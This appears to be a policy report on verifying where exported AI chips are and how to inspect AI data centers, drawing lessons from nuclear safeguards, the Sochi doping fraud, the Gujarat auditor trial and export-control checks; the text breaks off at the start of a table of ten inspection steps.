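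None of this can make up for inspectors not seeing a sample collected. After a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, OPCW investigators could not safely go there, so other people brought them samples. The investigators could vouch for those samples only from the moment they received them. Blood and tissue samples gave them stronger evidence, because they had watched medical staff take some of these from victims outside Syria. The Syrian government, which denied responsibility, also handed over samples from the town, and those contained sarin as well.

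### What samples revealed at prepared sites

Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths, labelled with codes, to several laboratories. A laboratory can measure the proportions of isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights, in a uranium particle about a hundredth as wide as a human hair. Those proportions show whether somebody has enriched the uranium. Repainting a room rarely removes every particle.

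| Site and year of sampling | What the host had done | What the samples contained | How long the dispute lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1992 | Declared a single small batch of plutonium and disguised a waste store | Plutonium separated on several occasions | Unresolved since 1992 |
| Kalaye workshop, Iran, 2003 | Delayed the sampling and renovated the rooms | Particles of low- and highly enriched uranium | About two months to an admission, and two years to explain most of the highly enriched particles |
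| Dair Alzour, Syria, 2008 | Leveled a bombed building and put up another | Particles of processed natural uranium | Three years to an IAEA finding; inquiries continued in 2025 |
| Turquzabad, Iran, 2019 | Removed containers and scraped the ground | Processed uranium particles, some with altered isotopes | Still open when inspectors lost access in 2025 |

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Its reactor fuel contained some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in about 14 years. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, so the process starts again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

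2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The wipes contained plutonium of several different ages, so there must have been more than one separation.

The traces couldn't show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and that was what governments most wanted to know. The answer probably lay in two waste stores. Workers had covered one of them with soil and plants. In 1993 the IAEA demanded to see both stores, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor and postponed the question, which was still unanswered when North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002.

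Iran let inspectors into parts of the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran in early 2003 but did not let them take samples until August. The inspectors noticed extensive renovation, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas, which it had previously denied. Some of the particles were highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA compared these particles with parts from Pakistan and by 2005 had largely accepted that explanation. The laboratories had measured the particles correctly, but treating them as proof that Iran had made bomb-grade uranium would have raised a false alarm.

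Israel's prime minister publicly named the Turquzabad warehouse, near Tehran, in September 2018, and satellite images showed trucks and containers leaving. Inspectors did not take samples until February 2019, yet the ground still held uranium particles. Iran's explanations never satisfied the IAEA. In May 2025 the agency concluded that the site had held containers from an old undeclared nuclear program, but it didn't know where they had gone. The samples showed what had been at Turquzabad, but the five-month delay had given Iran time to move the containers.

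In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and Syria cleared it away before IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008. The inspectors found uranium particles at the site. Syria said they came from the Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In 2011 the agency judged that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on the particles as well as images, purchases and the water-pumping equipment. It did not rule out an innocent source for the particles, because Syria had allowed only one visit. In 2025, after Syria's government fell, the agency reported finding similar particles at a related site.

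All four hosts left traces despite having months or years to prepare. But AI servers leave no such residue, so an inspector who enters an empty server room can't use a wipe sample to prove which chips were there. Inspectors will need records made while the machines were still in place.

### Sochi, where the host ran the laboratory

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the host ran the laboratory that tested athletes for banned drugs. Each athlete's urine went into two sealed bottles, A for testing and B for a second test if the athlete disputed the first. The bottle caps were supposed to be impossible to open without breaking them. The laboratory held international accreditation, and foreign experts worked inside it.

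Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the anti-doping laboratory at the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics, told The New York Times in May 2016 that his staff had swapped doped Russian athletes' urine for clean urine from the same athletes, frozen months earlier. At night, they passed the sealed bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Russian security agents took the bottles away and returned them open and undamaged.

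Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency, found physical evidence for this account. Some caps had scratches on the inside that ordinary use did not explain, some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, and two samples from women hockey players contained male DNA. Investigators could run these tests because the International Olympic Committee had taken the bottles to Lausanne for long-term storage.

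The bottles were good evidence of a scheme but weaker evidence against individual athletes. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of the 39 athletes whose appeals it decided, because it found too little evidence in each of their cases.

The codes on the bottles didn't prevent the fraud either, because the athletes sent their bottle numbers to the people organizing the swap. The host controlled the building, staff, storage and supply of clean replacements, so splitting the sample didn't help. Under the OPCW's procedure, the second portion would have left the country under somebody else's control. A data-center operator who stores the inspectors' sealed camera recordings on its own premises has the same opportunity to swap them.

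### Registering chips at the factory

A chip leaves the factory with a secret key, used for attestation, that identifies it. A registry would add the buyer and the intended address, then record every later sale, so that an inspector who found a chip in the wrong country could trace its last declared owner. The registry would also give her the complete list of chips she needs to draw a sample.

The custody record can go wrong each time a chip changes owner. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In September 2026 CSET recommended making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If each seller had to track only its own customer, a shell company in the middle could break the chain of custody.

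A registry records only what people report. A smuggler can give a real data center's address, as prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants did using false leases. Nobody will notice until somebody checks the building or the chip.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Ping-based location verification sets an upper limit on a chip's distance from a known place. A trusted computer there, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 150 × *t* kilometers of the server. Light travels about a third slower in optical cable, so 100 × *t* kilometers is a more realistic limit.

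If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within five milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. With several landmark servers, the chip must be in the area that is within range of all of them.

The operator can slow a reply but can't speed it up, so delay only makes the chip look farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that slowed replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which could alert regulators. GPS signals are more precise but easier to fake.

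CSET estimates that the system is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even that accuracy requires timing the reply to within about a third of a millisecond, including the time the chip needs to sign. The system would easily distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but it couldn't distinguish two neighboring data centers and couldn't always distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. It also can't show who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a remote customer in China.

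A thief who extracts the key could put it in a cheap device in Malaysia that responds in place of a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but nobody has shown that it works on hundreds of thousands of chips or against people trying to imitate the differences.

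Each measure therefore helps a visit in a different way:

| Measure | What it adds to a visit | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal on a carton or rack | The inspector can rely on her last test of the machine inside | A skilled host who recloses it, or a repair that gives an excuse for breaking it |
| Inspectors' own camera at the exits | A dated picture of anything large that leaves | A few chips in a backpack |
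| Tracker in a shipment | The route between the factory and the site | A smuggler who finds it and throws it away |
| Factory registry | A full list to sample from, and a declared owner for any chip found elsewhere | A false address, or a chip that the owner reports as scrapped |
| Timed signals | A warning that a chip has moved far | An unplugged chip, a stolen key, a short move or a remote customer |

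American authorities already put trackers in some server shipments that they consider likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. The trackers cover the time in transit, when the servers are off and timed signals are useless.

Unplugged chips are the hardest of these evasions to handle. Company-1 in the Supermicro case allegedly said that its servers were in warehouses, so it would have seemed normal for them not to reply. The regulator needs to limit how long a chip can go without replying. Suppose an honest operator has 10,000 chips and 1 percent are off for repair on any given day. Treating one missed reply as a violation would raise 100 false alarms a day, while sending an inspector after 30 days without a reply would raise far fewer. Replicas could not then pass as stored stock for long, because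 the inspector would ask to see the unresponsive machines run.

### What the CSET study found

CSET judged location methods on whether they were accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether regulators could verify the results. Only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

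Its researchers also simulated more than ten million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. That is a strong result on cost, since a server can check thousands of chips for little more than the price of checking one. Timed signals can't replace inspections, though, because a late reply is only a lead, and somebody still has to visit to learn whether the operator moved the chip, lost it or had a network fault.

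The study called the cost "feasible but non-trivial." The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had been more optimistic in 2024. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even if the true cost were many times higher, it would be small beside the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. CSET was more concerned that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. It expected timed signals to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise said nobody can know how much smuggling the signals would deter.

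CSET also advised letting companies try different methods before BIS chose one. It wanted a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip maker that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest.

### What Nvidia has released

Nvidia announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Nvidia said that its open-source software reports on the chips' use, configuration and faults, and that customers choose whether to install it. A smuggler would not install it. The service can indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

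On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for non-US "neoclouds," companies that rent out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. For comparison, one estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

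The requirement is a real change, but Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. If so, the older H100s already abroad would need another method. The rule also applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler might find it easier to pose as another kind of buyer.

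### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, but as of early December it was not law. Negotiators were considering adding it, along with two other chip bills, to the annual defense bill, whose final text was due that month.

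The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Options include timed signals and periodic on-site audits, so the department could satisfy the law without requiring any chip to report its location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound because a host who knows the schedule can bring the chips back before an audit.

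The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the announcement two weeks later makes it harder to argue that checking a chip's location is impossible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Nvidia also worries foreign customers will trust its chips less if Washington requires tracking.

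Supporters have answered such fears by leaving companies in charge. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that under the bill, companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. That protects customers' privacy, but the seller would decide whether a missing chip counts as diverted, and it may lose a large customer by saying so.

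## Who inspects, who pays and how the host influences them

The Chip Security Act would leave sellers to judge their own customers, but other inspectors can also have a reason to overlook violations. An inspector who brings good instruments, draws a fair sample and seals every carton may still file a false report because she would lose the next job if she filed an honest one. Economists have measured how large this problem can be in a randomized trial with polluting factories in India.

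### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which measures pollutants in their wastewater and chimney smoke. At first, each factory chose and paid its auditor. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

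Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system together with the regulator. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, chose 233 of them at random for the new system, and left the other 240 in the old one. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

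1. The researchers picked an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to check a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured again at the same spots.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees for each audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

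Near the end, the engineers also took repeat measurements at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of readings for dust in chimney smoke were over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. The auditors had put 73 percent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Inventing a number takes no effort, and one in that range is less conspicuous than a very low one.

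The figures for all pollutants together give a rough detection probability for each system, if the engineers' measurements count as the truth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Violations that the auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

The last row is an upper limit because auditors may have reported a few violations that did not exist. Even so, auditors went from reporting about a third of violations to reporting most of them, without better instruments. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, from 29 percent of all readings to about 5 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

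About six months after the last audits, pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports a 28 percent cut. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

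This pattern probably arose because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. About one factory in ten had lost its water or electricity supply as a penalty at least once in the year before the trial. Honest reports would probably have had less effect if the regulator had often not acted on them, just as many of BIS's unverified checks led to no listing.

The trial tested all four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence supports two of them. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, while reports in the old system stayed flat. In the old system, firms reported more accurately when engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients, apparently because they realized it could happen again.

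Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015, using software that gives neither the regulator nor the auditor a say. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, and they leave fees to later guidelines. A factory owner could therefore regain some influence, depending on how officials reconcile these provisions.

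### Factory audits for big brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labor, excessive hours and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analyzed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The analysis compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, which controls for lasting differences between factories.

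| Condition | Effect on violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | About 2% more |
| An all-female team instead of an all-male one | 6% more |
| A mixed team instead of an all-male one | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | About 3% more, which could be chance |

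Nobody knows how many violations these factories really had, so some of the differences may reflect stricter marking instead of better detection. The company did not assign auditors at random, but it chose them mostly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that lenient auditors went to the cleaner factories. Announced audits gave the factory several weeks' notice, but surprise may have made little difference because a factory can't quickly fix violations such as missing exits.

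The 8 percent difference is small compared with the Gujarat results, probably because the buyers usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and one company did all the audits. Unlike factories in Gujarat, a factory that paid the fee therefore had little chance to shop around for a lenient auditor. The settings are too different to prove much, but the comparison suggests that letting the host choose the inspector does more harm than letting the host pay.

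Buyers told the researchers that they chose an auditing company carefully but mostly let it pick the individual auditors. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly got their "friendly" auditor by influencing who was picked.

Carbon offsets are a more recent example of hosts choosing their auditors. A company buys credits from a project that promises to cut emissions, such as a protected forest, and the project hires the auditor who vouches for the cuts. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, write that more than 80 percent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. They blame both money and "an unconscious bias" toward the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). If they are right about the bias, choosing honest auditors would not prevent it.

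Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. Of the auditors approved by Verra, the largest credit registry, and still active at the end of 2024, 64 percent had validated at least one of these projects. A firm that validates hundreds of projects will probably get one wrong, so this figure is not an error rate, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to a few bad firms.

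### Familiar and tired inspectors

Returning inspectors may find less even when the host has no power over them. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida, where the inspectors are government employees. New inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than inspectors making a second visit. The analysis ruled out a close relationship between inspector and restaurant as the cause. Inspectors seem to pay closer attention on their first visit, and restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix that.

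Tiredness also affects inspections. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018), food inspectors cited fewer violations after doing more inspections earlier in the day. They also worked faster and cited fewer violations when they expected to finish later than usual. A host can exploit this without bribery. The Soviet hosts' long lunch in 1991 probably also left the visitors tired when they saw the laboratories. An inspector with 60 servers to start up should plan several days and be willing to stop and come back.

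### A certificate three weeks before a fire

On September 11, 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, according to Zaheer (2012), *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* describes a factory with too few fire exits and bars on every window. The group also cites a report by the organization behind SA8000, which found that the auditors missed falsified documents and that the factory kept them out of some areas.

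RINA (2018) answered that its two-stage audit was satisfactory and that the factory met the standard at the time. It said that evidence collected after the fire suggested the factory no longer did. RINA dated its assessment to two months before the fire, which would mean the certificate came about five weeks after the visit. In another statement, RINA denied contributing to the fire and said that enforcing safety rules was the job of the company first and the local authorities second.

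Part of this defense is plausible, since a manager can lock a door the day after an audit. But a building with enough exits rarely loses them in two months, and the bars would have been hard to miss if they were already there. A Karachi court convicted two men of arson in 2020, so an audit probably could not have prevented the fire, but working exits would have let more people out. If the factory kept auditors out of some areas, the auditors had no basis for certifying them and should have reported them as unverified.

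Survivors and labor groups complained about RINA in September 2018 to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required better auditing. The Italian office closed the case in December 2020 and recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture." An auditor that faces no heavier penalty has little financial reason to refuse a certificate.

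### Who makes the Commerce Department's checks

The host doesn't pay government inspectors, but their other duties may conflict with the check. In February 2025 GAO examined end-use checks on exported firearms, most of which came under BIS's control in 2020. BIS's own officers stationed abroad made 55 percent of these checks in fiscal years 2021 through 2023. Special agents on two-week trips from the United States made 38 percent, and diplomats made 7 percent.

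BIS still had only 11 of these overseas officer positions in October 2024. Of the 36 countries where the government sees a high risk of firearms diversion, 26 were outside any officer's area. The traveling agents could fill only part of the gap, because a pre-license check has to happen within 14 days. They book weeks ahead and generally travel between May and September, after Congress has passed a budget. BIS therefore asked diplomats to do some of the pre-license checks, which its officials consider the riskiest kind.

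Some of the diplomats work for the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. Its officers made 14 of the firearms checks, in 10 countries. In 11 of the 14 checks, an officer who took part also had the job of recruiting local buyers for the SHOT Show, an American gun trade fair. In two cases, the officer signed up the buyer for the fair while still completing the check on that buyer. Local embassy employees also made at least two checks alone, which BIS policy forbids except in extraordinary circumstances.

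GAO did not find that any of these officers had passed a bad buyer, and 14 checks are too few to measure bias. But the same conflict of interest could arise with AI chips, because an officer who introduces a server maker to a foreign data center could later have to inspect that data center. The trade agency told GAO that it had no plans to attend more gun fairs because it had turned to other priorities, including critical and emerging technologies.

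BIS's written procedure for end-use checks and its handbook for officers dated from 2016, and BIS said they needed updating. The four officers GAO interviewed either did not know about the procedure or found it unhelpful. One said that every officer writes up checks in a different format, which may be one reason the Inspector General later found so many incomplete files. None of the four had overlapped with the officer they replaced.

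BIS argued that new hires didn't need special training because its officers had law enforcement experience. GAO disagreed because BIS sometimes hires from other agencies, and the Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations.

In a June 2025 report, GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications and computer networks from foreign suppliers. Enforcement grew from 171 to 247 positions, while licensing went from 217 to 218. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 positions were vacant. BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, so it could not say how many inspectors it would need worldwide.

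### When inspectors also serve an intelligence agency

An inspector may also be too loyal to the government that sent her. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, had few resources of its own, so it borrowed experts from governments and relied on American spy planes for photographs.

By the mid-1990s, Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way. In 1996 UNSCOM began sending inspectors out with radio scanners and recorders to listen to those units, since an intercepted call might show where a convoy was heading. But UNSCOM needed help from foreign intelligence services to make sense of the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over the operation, and American analysts then decided what to pass back to UNSCOM. The recordings were valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, because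 the units that hid weapons records also guarded him.

By March 1999, American officials had admitted that the United States had eavesdropped with UNSCOM's help, but they said the aim was to uncover concealed weapons. The Washington Post reported that month that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The equipment reportedly picked up Iraqi military communications.

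For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM's inspectors of spying. It expelled the American inspectors in November 1997, and in January 1998 it blocked a team led by an American, Scott Ritter, whom it called a spy. It ended cooperation altogether that October, then backed down under threat of attack. The inspectors left in December, hours before American and British bombing began, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

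Spying can't be the main reason for Iraq's obstruction, which began in 1991, long before the scanners arrived. But the spying made Iraq's accusation partly true, which weakened the position of governments that wanted inspectors to return. The UN replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted on giving them no information in return. Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work through a UN account, but Iraq didn't control the money.

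A data-center operator would have similar fears, because an inspector's drive or power meter could conceal a device that copies customers' data or an AI model. Inspectors could address this by bringing two identical sets of equipment, letting the host pick one to take apart, and using the other. If one set in each pair hides a recorder, the host has a 50 percent chance of finding it on each visit and a 97 percent chance over five visits. If both sets hide one, a thorough host would find it on the first visit.

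### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the Gujarat package, which cut false compliance reports by 80% | Nobody has tested it alone |
| Payment from a common fund | Part of the Gujarat package; supplier-paid factory audits recorded 8% fewer violations | Does little if the host still picks the inspector |
| Repeat checks by a second team | Part of the Gujarat package; recently rechecked firms reported more accurately | Costs more, and the site can change between visits |
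| Rotation | Returning factory auditors recorded 4% fewer violations; new restaurant inspectors reported 13–18% more | Loses local knowledge |
| Mixed teams | Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male ones | All-female teams did almost as well, so the mixture may not be the cause |
| Recorded visits | No direct trial | A camera shows only what someone points it at |

The evidence is strongest for assigning inspectors at random, paying them from a central fund and repeating their measurements, and each of these probably depends on the others. If the host still chooses the inspector, a reputation for leniency will still attract work, even if a fund pays the fee. A randomly assigned inspector can collect the fee without visiting the site if nobody repeats the measurements.

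Rotating inspectors helps but is not enough alone. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were reporting only about a third of violations. Rotation also loses local knowledge, and BIS officers told GAO that knowing a region's business practices helped them spot warning signs. An agency could keep one experienced officer in the region and send a different colleague with her on each visit.

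Such a team would also be harder to bribe. In Gujarat the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, about $350, and someone diverting AI servers could easily offer an inspector a thousand times that. If one inspector in ten would accept, a host who needs both members of a team has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and every approach risks a report to the authorities. If the agency draws the names just before the visit, the host also has little time to find out whom to approach.

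Data centers need a higher rate of repeat checks than factories if each inspector visits fewer sites. An auditor in Gujarat who invented the results of 15 visits, each with a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, would have had about a 96 percent chance of being rechecked at least once. At the same rate, an inspector who visits only three data centers a year would have a 49 percent chance. To raise that to 95 percent, the agency would have to send a second team to about 63 percent of the sites. The two sets of results would be easier to compare than in Gujarat, where pollution varies from day to day. A server that had eight working chips on Monday should still have the same eight on Thursday, unless someone has moved or repaired it.

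Recording visits is cheap, but the closest evidence on whether it would improve inspections comes from a study of reminders. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that Florida's restaurant inspectors detected 11 percent more violations after the state gave them handheld devices listing about 1,000 things to check. Recording might have a similar effect by discouraging shortcuts, and it would let a supervisor check whether the inspector opened the server. The recording has to come from the inspector's own camera and go straight to her agency, unlike the photos and videos that Sun allegedly supplied to the absent auditor in the Supermicro case.

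## An inspection protocol for an AI data center, step by step

An inspector at an AI data center has to know what she is trying to establish. She may be checking that exported chips are still where the exporter said they would be, or that the site is following a rule about what its chips compute. Most of the methods that nuclear inspectors and accountants use for counting things also work for checking on chips, but a finished calculation leaves no physical object to count.

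Inspectors count the chips first, because nobody can verify what a data center computes without knowing which chips it has. A site can pass this count and still fail the check of what it computes.

### What the law requires and permits

American export law now covers both purposes. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the sender knows will supply "significant" computing power to certain foreign-linked companies. The rule applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

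Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. About 750 H100s reach the threshold, which is 94 eight-chip servers, or two truckloads. The limit applies to the total in a single data center or the combined total in several linked ones that share work. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, are exempt.

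Exporters need a license to ship chips to the five higher-risk countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The exception is when the buyer has a US headquarters or parent company and the exporter files reports. Data centers and chip exporters everywhere must research their customers, including the customers' indirect owners.

The rule's official summary and Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mention licenses, customer research and reporting, but no new right to enter a data center. BIS could make access a condition of a license, and the rule will give it many more licenses to work with. It could not do this at American-owned data centers in the five countries if their chips need no license. BIS has also warned governments that tolerate evasion to expect consequences such as import restrictions, which gives it leverage when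 it asks for access.

Records are also limited. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs. Only data centers in a pre-approval program must keep them and report twice a year. For everyone else, BIS has license applications and export filings, which show what companies shipped over the years but not what a site holds today.

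### Where the published proposals agree

Most published proposals for inspecting data centers are meant for international AI agreements, not export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit for two ideas that later authors kept: tracking every new chip from the factory to a known building, and rerunning part of a developer's declared work to check the declaration. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorized training or unauthorized data centers, sorted partly by how much consent each needs. Satellites need little or no consent, while a visit needs the suspected country's approval.

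Two longer reports followed in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six layers of verification, each of which could eventually verify an agreement by itself. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions would be more likely to hold up.

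| Proposal | Role of people at the site | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspect data centers and chip factories, sometimes by challenge | The suspected country agrees to visits |
| Baker and colleagues | Inspect, interview staff and attach monitoring devices | Researchers solve the remaining technical problems, and a violation takes thousands of chips for months |
| Harack and colleagues | Inspect, sometimes by challenge, and install tamper-proof cameras | Technical and political conditions are poor |
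| Avellar and Grunewald | Check a random sample of chips, as BIS officers or private auditors | Reliable records show which chips belong there |
| CSET | Follow up leads from timed signals | Chips are switched on and connected |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, and six challenge inspections. This agreement is not fully independent, because some people worked on several of the proposals. Miles Brundage, for example, is an author of both July 2025 reports. Koopmanschap and Barten also found that the proposals focus on controlling known facilities and pay less attention to finding hidden ones, which gets harder as violations require less computing.

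Researchers disagree more about whether inspections would withstand a determined cheat than about whether they can start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labor-intensive. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits, whose top level adds short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive testing of samples and monitoring for active deception. The scale's developers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible." A protocol to catch replicas needs several of these features, and nobody has tried them together at a data center.

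Avellar and Grunewald propose the protocol closest to what an export agency could carry out next year. Inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample, look for tampered labels and probe the equipment to see that it works. They mention attestation as a slower, stronger confirmation. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but this is their judgment, not a test result. In the Supermicro case, company auditors visited or relied on photos and did not stop the orders. The rating is fair only if the visit includes tests that a replica would fail.

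### Ten steps and the failures behind them

| Step | When | Earlier failure that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
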